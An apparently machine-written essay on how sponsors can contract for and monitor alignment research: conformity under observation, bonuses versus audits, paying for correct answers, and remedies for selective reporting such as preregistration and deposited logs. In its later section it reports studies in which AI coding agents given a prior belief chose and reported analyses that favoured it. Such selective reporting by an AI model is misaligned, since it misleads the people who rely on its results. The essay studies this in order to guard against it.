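Suppose the principal finds out only whether the expert chose correctly. Her best way to look able is to be right, so she follows her own judgement. Averaged over the two kinds of expert, she is right three-quarters of the time when the answer is A and half the time when it is B, which makes 5/8 of the time overall.

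Now suppose the principal also sees which action she chose, and expects her to follow her judgement. If the answer was A and she chose it, the principal's estimate of the chance that she is able rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the answer was A and she chose B, the estimate falls to zero, because an able expert never makes that mistake. If the answer was B, the estimate stays at 1/2 whatever she chose. Choosing A can only help her reputation, so she chooses it even when her judgement favours B. Once the principal realises this, it learns nothing from her choice. In the best outcome still available, she is right only half the time, and the principal learns nothing about her ability.

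In alignment research, A might be a method that leading laboratories are known for, and B an unfashionable alternative. A researcher who privately thinks the fashionable method will fail on her problem may use it anyway to look like a strong researcher if the funder is watching her choices.

This happens only when one choice is much better evidence of ability than the other. In the example, if able experts were also right at least three-quarters of the time when the answer was B, the expert could follow her judgement while being watched. The principal would then benefit from watching her, because it would get equally good decisions and learn more about her ability.

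Prat also shows that an expert whose actions are observed is more likely to conform when the principal is less likely to see the consequences, because only the fear of visible failure deters the expert from conforming. This is worrying for alignment because a funder may wait years to learn whether a method works on much more capable models, but can hear about the choice of method every month. A funder that sees results quickly, for example from attempts to break a safeguard, can watch the team's choices with less risk of conformity.

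There is little direct evidence for the theory. Prat cites a 1992 study in which American pension funds, whose clients discuss strategy with the managers, performed worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at returns. Conformity could explain the difference, but it was only one of several hypotheses in the study.

A funder can still guard against the problem cheaply by having different people check effort and judge ability. An outside auditor could read the logs and tell the funder only whether the team did the agreed work and reported all of it. The people who decide on the next grant would judge the results without knowing which choices looked clever at the time. They would lose some useful information about the researchers, but the researchers would have less reason to choose methods just to impress them.

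### Cutting pay after good news

A sponsor that receives regular reports might also use them to set pay. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, shows why it would backfire to offer a smaller bonus for finishing once a researcher has found an early sign that a project will work, even though she then needs less encouragement to continue.

In Li's model, a project is either promising or unpromising, and at first neither the sponsor nor the researcher knows which. In each period, the researcher privately decides whether to put in effort. Effort can produce a success, which both sides see and which ends the contract, or a finding that only the researcher sees. Either kind of project can produce a success, though a promising one does so more often. Only a promising project can produce a finding, so a finding proves that the project is promising. The work is worth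 the effort only if the project is promising. Both sides care about average payoffs and not about risk. The sponsor sets the terms at the start and cannot charge the researcher money.

Li gives a numerical example, which is easier to follow if a period's work costs £10,000. The project has a 75% chance of being promising. Each period of work has a 50% chance of success if the project is promising and a 10% chance if it is not. A promising project also has a 10% chance of yielding a finding.

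If the sponsor could see findings, it would offer about £36,800 for a success in any of the first three periods and cut the bonus to £20,000 once a finding appeared. A researcher who knows that the project is promising has an even chance of earning the £20,000, so her expected pay just covers her costs. But if only she can see findings, she will hide one made in the first period, because she expects no profit if she reports it and about £12,600 if she hides it and keeps working for the larger bonus.

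The sponsor could prevent this by paying her more after a report. Li proves that it can do just as well by ignoring reports and announcing at the start a schedule of success bonuses that vary only with the date. In the example, the bonus is about £35,700 in the first period, £36,100 in the second, £36,800 in the third and £20,000 from then on. After the third period, a researcher without a finding is too pessimistic to work for £20,000 and stops, while one with a finding continues.

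The bonus rises at first because another incentive weakens. A researcher who makes an early finding knows that the project is promising and can keep working for the generous bonuses. That prospect helps motivate her at the start, but it shrinks as the generous periods run out, so the sponsor has to offer more for success itself.

Demanding proof of each finding makes no difference in Li's model, because the researcher is tempted to hide real findings, not to invent them. Complete logs that the sponsor could read would help, but they would save it only about £20 in this example. In another of Li's examples, secrecy reduces the sponsor's expected profit by about 0.1%. Sponsors have better reasons for reading logs than adjusting bonuses.

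Li compares the result with practice at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH uses required annual progress reports to decide whether to continue a project, but it generally sets each year's amount when it first makes the award. The resemblance is limited because NIH grants mostly pay for the costs of research, while Li's contract pays only for success. NIH may also fix the amounts in advance simply because that makes budgeting easier.

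Li also considers findings that prove a project is unpromising. A researcher gains nothing by hiding this bad news if it arrives often enough that its absence is a good sign, and if further work on an unpromising project would be a waste. The sponsor then offers a bonus that just covers the cost of work for a researcher who has had no bad news. One who has had bad news no longer finds the bonus worth pursuing and stops. If even an unpromising project is worth continuing, the sponsor would have to offer a larger bonus after bad news, and a researcher who has had none might invent some to get it.

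The result about good news also depends on conditions that alignment projects often don't meet. Few early results in alignment are conclusive about a project's prospects, although Li shows that a fixed schedule remains nearly optimal if findings are almost conclusive. If the researcher can hide a success as well as a finding, a rising bonus gives her a reason to delay announcing the success, and Li finds that the bonus should then never rise.

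A larger difference is that the researcher in Li's model gains nothing from continuing a project except the chance of a bonus. A university team paid monthly receives salaries for as long as the grant lasts, so it has a strong reason to hide bad news that would end it. Li notes that when agents benefit from prolonging a project, as in some earlier models, the best contracts do use progress reports. A sponsor that wants to hear early that a project is failing could promise to pay the team for several months after it reports the problem, or let the team spend the rest of the grant on another question.

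## Choosing between output pay and monitoring

In the worked example, the bonus and the audited wage both get the researcher to do £60,000 of work, so a sponsor that cares only about cost should choose the cheaper one. If the researcher can't make a null result look like a positive one, the bonus contract costs £100,000 on average, of which £40,000 is rent. A wage with an audit every time costs £60,000 plus the cost of the audit, so it is cheaper whenever an audit costs less than £40,000.

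If she can dress up a null result, the bonus contract costs about £198,000 on average. The monitored contract costs the same as before, because a wage that ignores the result gives her no reason to falsify it. When an audit costs more than £60,000, the sponsor does best to audit only some projects, and its total cost is 2√(£60,000 × k), where k is the price of one audit. The two contracts cost the same when:

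2√(£60,000 × k) = £198,333
k ≈ £164,000

At that price, the sponsor would audit about 60% of projects and pay a wage of about £99,000.

The comparison still makes the bonus look better than it is, because it ignores the harm from false results. Under the bonus, the sponsor pays for a null result presented as a success in one project in five. If each of these cost the sponsor a further £100,000, perhaps because it relied on a monitor that does not work, the break-even price would rise to about £199,000. Audit errors lower the break-even price. If an audit catches 80% of shirkers and wrongly fails 10% of honest researchers, the price falls to about £23,000 if no researchers present null results as successes, and to about £125,000 if some do.

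The sponsor could also keep the bonus and pay an expert to apply a stricter acceptance test. If the expert charges £20,000 either to audit the work or to run the test, the total cost is £80,000 with an audit and £120,000 with a test strict enough to make it unprofitable to dress up results. But the test also shows whether the monitor works, whereas an audit checks only that the researcher did the work, so the sponsor has to trust her account of the result.

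### Rewards outside the contract

That trust is reasonable in the example because the researcher gains nothing from a success once her pay is fixed. The most important thing the example leaves out is that positive findings help real academics publish, get jobs and win their next grant.

Suppose a success is worth V to her career, and that journals and hiring committees, like the sponsor's acceptance test, accept 40% of dressed-up nulls. Dressing one up costs her £30,000, so even on a fixed wage she will do it if 0.4V is more than £30,000, that is, if V is more than £75,000. That seems quite possible for a junior researcher whose next job depends on one paper.

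An audit that checks only for effort would miss selective reporting, because the researcher did the work. The auditor would also have to compare her report with a full record of the experiments. Another remedy is to settle the career reward before anyone knows the result, as a journal does when it accepts a registered report.

Career rewards reduce the bonus needed to make a researcher work. If a success is worth £75,000 to her career and she cannot present a null result as a success, a bonus of £125,000 is enough, instead of £200,000. But if she can, the career reward adds to the bonus and strengthens the temptation to do so.

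The example also treats a null result as worthless, although a careful account of why a monitor failed could save other teams months. It assumes that the sponsor has already chosen the researcher, but in practice the contract affects who applies. A bonus attracts people who expect to succeed, or to pass the test even if they don't, while a wage also attracts people who doubt the project will work.

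### What the contract pays on

The example concerns a tool that either works or does not. Much alignment research instead answers a question, such as whether a safeguard will hold on a more capable model. Economists study this as a problem of buying information. Their conclusions depend heavily on what is "contractible", meaning what both sides can establish well enough for a payment based on it to be enforceable.

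The sponsor does best when it can base payment on the exact experiment the researcher runs. Wang (2026) assumes this in *Contracting for Information* and describes the outcome as an upper bound on what a sponsor could achieve with weaker contracts. Even then, the researcher knows more about his costs than the sponsor does, and he can invest beforehand in tools or data that make later studies cheaper. With two possible cost levels, the sponsor sometimes fails to encourage an investment that would be worthwhile overall, because some of the gain would go to the researcher. With more cost levels, it can also encourage too much investment. An alignment sponsor that pays study by study might likewise leave laboratories with too little shared software for running experiments.

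Often the sponsor sees only the result. Suppose a team attacks a safeguard, finds a serious flaw on the third day and stops. The sponsor cannot tell whether the team would have continued for six months if it had found nothing. Yoder (2022), in *Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers*, models research into a question with two possible answers, where only the researcher knows their own costs. He proves that a sponsor that pays according to results can still get the same research, at the same expected cost, as one that pays according to methods.

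Yoder's theorem supports output contracts, but its proof assumes "hard information", which the researcher can neither falsify nor conceal. His example is drug trials, which American law requires companies to register and report. He says that academic researchers who can report selectively do not produce hard information. A sponsor therefore has to prevent selective reporting before relying on his theorem.

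The theorem also covers only two possible truths. Wang's earlier paper, *Contracting with Heterogeneous Researchers* (2023), extends the model to more than two, where paying on results matches paying on methods only if the chosen experiments vary with researchers' costs in a particular way. The original theorem therefore fits the question "Does this model have the flaw?" better than "Which of five mechanisms causes it?"

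### Paying for a correct answer

A sponsor that eventually learns the truth can contract for research without seeing the researcher's method or evidence. In *Buying Opinions*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) study a researcher who can investigate however he likes and whose findings nobody can verify. They prove that the sponsor can still get him to acquire any information it wants, short of complete certainty, and report it honestly, by paying him according to how his report compares with the truth.

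Suppose a sponsor wants to know whether a safeguard that works on today's models will work on the next generation. The two answers are equally likely. A study costing £60,000 gives the right answer 80% of the time, and a guess gives it half the time. If the sponsor pays X for a correct report and nothing for a wrong one, the researcher will do the study when:

0.8X − £60,000 ≥ 0.5X
X ≥ £200,000

She also has no reason to misreport, because the answer she believes is the one most likely to earn her the money. This contract pays as much for a null result as for a positive one, so it avoids a major defect of the bonus for a working monitor.

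This contract is expensive. The researcher's expected pay is £160,000, of which £100,000 is rent. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that the sponsor can avoid paying rent if the researcher does not mind risk and the sponsor can impose large enough penalties. In this example, the sponsor would pay £100,000 for a correct answer and charge £100,000 for a wrong one, which a university is unlikely to accept. Without penalties, the sponsor can still avoid overpaying if the information is cheap to acquire, or if the researcher has such good alternatives that the sponsor would have to offer her a large sum anyway. If she dislikes risk, any contract of this kind costs more than paying for effort the sponsor can see.

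*Contracts for acquiring information* (Clark and Reggiani, 2021) adds a way to avoid paying for luck. In its model, the researcher also makes the decision, and both the decision and the truth are verifiable. The best contract gives the researcher a share of the value produced, adjusted for how favourable the circumstances were. Because the researcher cannot change the circumstances, the adjustment does not weaken the incentive to investigate. The contract needs a further correction when pay cannot fall below a limit. Applied to alignment, this suggests that a team should not earn more just because the model it tested had many flaws.

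### When the truth comes late or never

These contracts work for some alignment questions. If a researcher predicts that a safeguard will survive a particular attack, the sponsor can run the attack. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize could also have used one by holding back part of each prize until someone had tried the winning task on a larger model.

The answers to questions about much more capable models may not be known for years. By then, the student who did the work will have left, and the laboratory will have had to pay its staff from some other source. The sponsor could pay sooner by basing payment on an early test, such as one on a mid-sized model. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) shows that even a very noisy signal can be enough to induce the research, but that the cost can grow without limit as the signal gets noisier.

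In the safeguard example, suppose the sponsor pays when the report agrees with the early test.

| How often the early test is right | Bonus needed | Researcher's expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £200,000 | £160,000 |
| 90% | £250,000 | £185,000 |
| 70% | £500,000 | £310,000 |
| 55% | £2,000,000 | £1,060,000 |
| 50% | No bonus works | — |

The study costs £60,000 in every row. If the test is right 55% of the time, studying the question raises her chance of agreeing with the test by only three percentage points, so the bonus has to be very large.

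When there are only two possible truths, any informative test is enough. With more than two, the test must also distinguish each truth from a mixture of the others. Suppose a monitor might work on all future models, on some or on none. If the test gives the same mix of results when the truth is "some" as when a coin toss decides between "all" and "none", the researcher's average pay for any report will be the same in both cases. The sponsor then cannot reward her specifically for recognising "some", however large the bonus.

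Xia also assumes that the researcher can learn about the test only by learning about the truth. Alignment sponsors could easily break this assumption. A researcher who knows that her pay depends on a test on a particular mid-sized model can try the safeguard on that model, which may be much easier than working out what will happen on a more capable one. The sponsor should therefore keep the details of the test secret, or choose them after she reports.

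Some questions will never be settled by a test. For example, if developers never build a certain kind of system, nobody will find out whether a proposed safeguard would have controlled it. Whitmeyer and Zhang call the situation "hopeless" when the researcher is the sponsor's only source of information about the truth. Her pay then cannot depend on whether her report is correct, so it gives her no reason to find out the truth.

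A possible compromise is to base pay on what the sponsor decides after its own assessment. Baseball teams do this when they pay a scout a bonus if a recommended player makes the team. An alignment sponsor could pay a bonus if it adopts a proposed safeguard. However, Whitmeyer and Zhang show that such contracts cannot induce the researcher to produce every kind of information, may leave the researcher with more rent and can distort the sponsor's own decision. For example, a sponsor that must pay on adoption has a reason to reject a safeguard only slightly better than its current one.

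### Evidence from research funding

The theory describes what a contract could achieve more fully than what happens when funders use one. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) notes that economists have given grants only limited attention. The best-known comparison of two ways of funding academics comes from biomedicine.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American non-profit, with similar scientists who relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI typically appoints a scientist for five years and usually renews the appointment at least once. It funds people and lets them change projects. If it ends an appointment, it pays for two more years while the scientist looks for other money. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five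 years and pays for a specified project, and the NIH is much less forgiving of failure when it decides on renewal.

Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI investigators with winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, because the investigators were already exceptional when they were appointed and an average NIH grantee would have been a poor comparison. They started with 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 prize winners, then dropped those without a close enough counterpart, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as previous highly cited papers, NIH funding and career stage, and gave more weight to prize winners who looked more like HHMI investigators. They then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

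The HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, the number in the top 5% by citations by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by about 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, which suggests that they were taking more risks. Their output did not begin to diverge from the comparison group's until four or five years after the appointments, so a funder that judged the programme after three years would have seen no benefit.

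HHMI still considered results. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second. A scientist's achievements predicted the outcome of the second review but not the first. Investigators submitted only their five most notable papers, so they gained little from publishing many minor ones. This looks like an output contract with a long delay, whereas the NIH grants combined output incentives with closer control over the project. The study therefore cannot show whether paying for outputs is generally better than monitoring.

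The HHMI evidence also cannot fully separate the effect of HHMI's terms from its choice of people. The committee may have chosen scientists who were about to try something new anyway. HHMI investigators had generous research budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Citations measure how much attention a paper receives, which is a poor guide to whether an alignment method works.

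Tighter grant monitoring might have prevented the work for which the geneticist Mario Capecchi later shared a Nobel Prize. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised him to drop one of his three proposed projects, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH funded him anyway, and he put almost all his effort into the gene-altering project. Within four years, he had strong evidence that it could work. A funder that paid him monthly against milestones for the other two projects would probably have stopped him.

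Ederer and Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013) avoids the selection problem because it reports a laboratory experiment. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Some received a fixed wage, some a share of the profits from every round, and some a share of the profits from only the last ten. The last group explored more and was more likely to find the best strategy. Running a lemonade stand is far simpler than doing research, but the result supports the idea that people explore more when early failure doesn't reduce their pay and later success increases it.

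In the same experiment, the threat of early termination discouraged exploration. This is a problem for sponsors of open-ended research, because the right to stop paying may be their main protection. A company that pays for research risks the researchers spending the money on other projects. In *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (2010), Lerner and Malmendier examined 584 biotechnology agreements and found that the paying company was more likely to get the right to terminate, together with broad rights to the results, when the agreement could not specify a lead product in advance. Their data show which terms companies chose, but do not directly test whether those terms led to better research.

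The two findings are easier to reconcile if termination costs the sponsor money. In Lerner and Malmendier's model, a payment due on termination discourages the sponsor from ending a project opportunistically. In Ederer and Manso's experiment, compensating people whose participation ended early reduced the harm to exploration. HHMI's two years of further funding serves a similar purpose. An alignment sponsor could promise several months' pay after a project ends so that it hears bad news early. The promise would also let the team take a risk without making its staff's jobs depend on the next report, though the sponsor would sometimes have to pay a team that had done poor work.

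### Choosing for four kinds of work

The choice between output pay and monitoring depends on whether the sponsor can check the answer or observe the work. For open-ended conceptual work, it usually can't do either well. A long appointment judged on a few pieces of work seems the best option in that case, although the evidence for it comes from a different field.

| Work | What to pay on | What to monitor | How the choice fails |
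|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof of an agreed theorem that a computer program accepts, with smaller payments for useful partial results | Very little of the work; an expert should check the theorem's assumptions before anyone signs | The proof is correct but its assumptions do not fit real AI systems, or the laboratory cannot afford to work for an uncertain payment |
| Dataset or benchmark | Delivery and a check on hidden models, with part of the fee held back until a test on a later model | How the team collected, labelled and discarded examples | The team chooses examples that suit known models, or the benchmark stops being informative as models improve |
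| Search for failures in a safeguard | Completion of an agreed search, with the same pay whether or not the team finds a flaw | Full logs of the attempts, and how many deliberately planted flaws the team finds | The team follows the protocol without much imagination, or gets good at finding planted flaws and misses natural ones |
| Open-ended conceptual work | Salaries for several years, with renewal based on a few pieces of work and a paid notice period | Whether the researcher is working on the broad problem, through occasional expert discussion | The sponsor pays for years of weak work, or reviewers reward familiar ideas because nobody can yet tell which ones are right |

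## Preventing selective reporting by the researcher

Under any contract, the researcher decides which results to report. A bonus for a working monitor tempts her to hide failures and keep trying analyses until one passes. If renewal depends on her monthly reports, she is also tempted to leave out setbacks and failed runs.

The direction of the bias depends on what the team is paid for. A team paid for finding flaws will tend to report too many. Suppose it sends 200 prompts to a perfectly safe model, and the program that grades the answers wrongly marks 1% of harmless ones as harmful. Unless someone rereads the answers, the team will have about two false flaws to report. A team paid for a working safeguard will tend to exaggerate its success, for example by reporting only the score of its best training run.

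The published evidence on AI safety therefore overstates some dangers and understates others. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety tests of language models go wrong, warns against treating either academic papers on attacks or companies' safety reports as an unbiased census. Models with public weights can also be attacked in more ways, so a longer list of known flaws may only mean that people could test them more thoroughly. Reports can also be selective about which version of a model they cover. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, criticises reports that cover only models with safeguards already in place. Such a model can look less dangerous than it will be once someone gets past the safeguards.

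Reporting only the successes is sometimes legitimate. To show that a prompt can defeat a safeguard, a team needs only one case that others can reproduce, even if it took a thousand attempts to find. But to claim that the safeguard fails 30% of the time, the team has to count every attempt.

### How repeated tries produce a result

By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. A single test of a false claim therefore has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If a team runs 20 independent tests of false claims, the chance of at least one positive is:

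1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Selective reporting can also inflate scores. Suppose a team makes ten equally good training runs, and each score includes random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the noise is normally distributed, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score. A team that reports only that run gains about 3 points without improving anything.

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one false positive | Average gain from reporting the best score |
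|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 points |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 40% | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 64% | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 92% | 4.5 points |

In the worked example, a null result presented as a positive finding passed the sponsor's test 40% of the time. When there is no real effect, a researcher needs only ten independent tests at the 5% level to have about a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

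Analyses of the same data tend to agree, so each extra one raises the chance of a false positive by less than the table suggests. If a team checks its results each time another fifth of the data comes in, and stops at the first positive result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14% rather than 23%, which is still almost three times the 5% the team would claim.

A reader who knows that a team ran 20 tests can correct for them. The simplest way is to divide the 5% significance threshold by 20, to 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%. But readers can't make this correction if the paper mentions only one test.

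### Choices that multiply the runs

A team can rerun an alignment experiment after changing the seed (a number that fixes the random part of training or sampling), rewording the prompt, switching models, replacing the grader that scores the answers, or choosing a different point to stop training or collecting data. Five seeds, four prompts, three models, two graders and two stopping points make 240 versions of one experiment, and a researcher could defend almost any of them.

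*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) showed how much such choices can affect a result. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing language models for anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to drift towards a number that someone has just seen. The versions differed in model family, instructions, questions and treatment of outliers, among other things. Depending on the version, the models appeared to show strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could choose three models from different families that all showed the effect and present their agreement as a check on the finding.

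The cost of recruiting and paying participants limits how many versions of a study on people researchers try. Vaccaro points out that running one more version of an experiment on an AI model takes seconds and costs pennies. Large training runs remain expensive, so the temptation to try many versions and report only the favorable results is probably greatest in tests of finished models.

### A leaderboard with private entries

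Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested several private versions of a model on it before publishing one score. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including versions on a separate vision leaderboard. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

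"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much a developer can gain by submitting several models to Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best score. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. LMArena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any company could test as many versions as the system had room for and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

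The two sides disagree most about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports in its main text a simulated gain of about 50 points from choosing the best of 20 versions, but its summary box puts the gain at about 100 points for only ten versions. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

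The disagreement is mainly about how much the scores vary. The highest score among 50 equally good models is, on average, about 2.2 standard deviations above their true score, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, probably more than voting noise alone would produce. If the versions differ that much, some are better than others, and part of the company's gain is real. The operators also made this point. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models.

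LMArena's leaderboard policy of September 2025 still lets companies test several private versions. If a company releases one, LMArena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. This is a good remedy for lucky scores, because the luck does not carry over to new votes. But the preliminary mark doesn't show how many versions the company tried.

### When an AI agent does the analysis

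AI agents that write and run their own code make it very cheap to try many analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and question but opposing beliefs, for example that immigration raises support for the welfare state or that it lowers it. They did not tell any agent to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models, in ten rounds of ten, and chose one to report. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

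On all four questions in the study, the agents' reports leaned towards the beliefs the agents had been given. This happened even after the researchers had scrambled the immigration data to remove any real link with attitudes. Yet an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and in a sample of 40, 31 were approved by most of the human experts who read them. The logs were far more revealing, because they showed that agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between their results grew as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose which result to report.

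Other studies found less bias, or less consistent bias. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) explicitly told two agents to choose, from the defensible analyses, the result closest to a given hypothesis. The agents' estimates barely changed. The share of significant negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals, although the first agent did change its written verdict. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that leading agents refused to select results in one setting but selected them in up to 100% of their analyses in another. It proposes a statistical correction for this selection. Little of this evidence concerns alignment experiments, but it shows that a sponsor cannot rely on an agent to refuse.

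AI agents can also help expose selective reporting. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used agents to re-test 324 finance papers. For each paper, one agent fixed the list of alternative analyses before any agent ran them, so the results could not influence the list. Miao and colleagues propose a similar check, in which agents sample many plausible analyses and estimate how often such an analysis would support a claim at least as extreme as the published one. They applied it to an earlier study in which human teams had analysed the immigration data, and 13.5% of the teams' analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' results. An alignment sponsor could run this check on any project that delivers its data.

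### Committing to a plan

Preregistration is the easiest remedy for selective reporting, but also the weakest. The team publishes its hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro offers a template for experiments on AI models that covers the exact model version, the full prompts, the sampling settings, the grader's instructions and how to treat refused or garbled answers. Filling it in probably takes days.

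A dishonest team can run the experiment before it writes the plan, or register several plans and publish the one that worked. A vague plan leaves most of the choices open, and even a precise one achieves little if nobody compares it with the paper. Teams using Vaccaro's template report how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, which helps only if they answer truthfully. A sponsor could at least require every plan under its grant to appear on one public list, so that abandoned plans are visible.

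Plans also make research more rigid. Kasy and Spiess (2022), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, worked out when that rigidity is worthwhile. In their model, an analyst reports results to a decision-maker, such as a journal editor or a drug regulator. The analyst always wants a favourable decision and can withhold results but not falsify them. The decision-maker does not know which results exist, so the analyst can claim that a missing experiment never took place.

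A plan is valuable when the researcher and the decision-maker have conflicting interests, results are easy to hide, and the researcher knows something useful in advance, such as which experiments are feasible. If their interests are the same, they don't need a plan. A researcher choosing what to try next for her own purposes, for example, has no reason to mislead herself. They also don't need one if the decision-maker can see which results exist, because it can reject any report that leaves one out.

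In one of Kasy and Spiess's examples, an analyst has up to ten estimates of an effect that does not exist and can choose which to report. If the decision-maker takes the reported estimates at face value, a test that should accept a false claim 5% of the time accepts it almost half the time. If the decision-maker requires all ten estimates, it will usually reject true claims too, because some estimates are missing for innocent reasons. The best rule is to let the analyst choose a valid test before seeing the data, and then assume the worst about any result the test needs but the report omits.

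Suppose an alignment team hopes to test a monitor on six models but expects to get access to only four. The team can register those four, and the sponsor can count any that are missing from the report as failures. If the sponsor wrote the list without knowing which models the team expected to get, it might include all six, and then it could not tell whether a missing result meant a failure or a lack of access.

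A rigid plan loses more statistical power when the team is unsure what data it will have. In a numerical example, Kasy and Spiess compare the best possible plan with a simple one of the kind researchers actually write. When the analyst knows which data will be available, the best plan detects an effect 52% of the time and the simple plan 50%. When the analyst does not know, the best plan detects it 32% of the time and the simple plan 26%. These comparisons leave out the work of writing a complicated plan and the possibility that concern for reputation or a demanding reviewer would limit selective reporting without a plan.

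Exploratory alignment research cannot be preregistered, because researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. Kasy and Spiess's reasoning suggests that exploration does not need a plan. A team needs one when it makes a claim that others will rely on. Suppose a researcher reads hundreds of transcripts and notices that a model hides its mistakes more often when it is told that someone will grade its work. She can register this pattern as a prediction, with a fixed prompt and grader, and test it on 500 new conversations and two models that she has not yet examined. If the models are already trained, this costs little compared with a second medical trial.

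Sometimes researchers cannot test a finding a second time. A strange behaviour may appear in a single training run that is too expensive to repeat, or conceptual work may not yet lead to a testable prediction. The researchers should then present the finding as a hypothesis and explain how they arrived at it.

### Accepting the paper before the results exist

A plan does not stop journals from preferring positive results. A registered report deals with this by having the journal decide whether to publish before the team collects any data. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes the procedure. Reviewers assess the question and method, and if they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the agreed method. The authors can make only minor changes, with the editor's permission, but they may add exploratory analyses at the end.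 The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared all 71 registered reports in psychology published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Researchers chose which format to use, so this was not an experiment. They may have preferred registered reports for replications or for hypotheses they already doubted, and either would lower the share of positive results. The comparison covers one hypothesis per paper in one field, and we cannot tell from it which positive results were true. But 96% is suspicious even without a comparison. If every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only about 80% of the results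 would be positive.

The gap appears to be smaller for preregistration in general. *Preregistration in practice* cites two other comparisons in psychology. One found 64% positive results with preregistration and 79% without, and the other found 48% and 66%. The samples differ, and both preregistered groups include some registered reports, so these figures are only weak evidence that the stricter format works better. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) still considered the evidence on whether registered reports reduce bias relatively thin.

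Some evidence suggests that registered reports do not make research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and saw no difference in novelty or creativity.

The main drawback for alignment research is delay. A team might wait months for reviewers to approve its plan, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one it meant to test. The plan could give a rule for choosing the model rather than name one, such as the most capable model publicly available on the day of acceptance. A team can still cheat by running the experiment before it submits the plan, but this only works if reviewers accept the method without changes.

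### Paying for every result

The sponsor can apply the same principle to payment by paying for a completed protocol whatever the results. In the worked example, it might pay the researcher £10,000 for each of six models on which she tests her monitor and reports the result, whether or not the monitor works, so she would lose £10,000 by leaving out a failure.

This follows from a general condition in Kasy and Spiess that a decision rule works only if reporting an additional result never leaves the analyst worse off. A fixed fee for each model satisfies this condition, but a bonus based on a monitor's average score violates it if the researcher can leave out the models that lower the average.

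The sponsor must pay in full for null results, and for later tests that the first two may have made pointless. It can limit the waste by agreeing in advance on a rule for stopping early. The researcher can still defeat the contract's purpose by testing carelessly or by proposing models on which she privately expects the monitor to work. She may also care more about her next job than about £10,000. A registered report would help with that, and the sponsor could pay for the work only after a journal has accepted the plan.

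### Depositing the logs

A stronger requirement is that the team deposit its full experiment logs, including crashes and abandoned attempts. This suits exploratory work too, because the team does not have to predict anything. A public log also makes it harder for a sponsor to suppress a result.

The sponsor can pay for all the project's computing directly and compare the bills with the log, which makes it harder for the team to run unflattering tests on a hidden account. If the provider charged for four times as much computing as the log accounts for, the team has to explain the difference. But many tests of public models are cheap enough for a researcher to pay for herself, and the sponsor would not see those bills.

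AI agents could reduce the time it takes experts to review the logs by doing a first pass, for example counting the runs that resemble the one in the paper, and leaving only the unclear cases to an expert. If the logs contain working attacks on a safeguard or confidential details of a model, the team has to deposit them with someone who can restrict access.

### Leaving the final test to someone else

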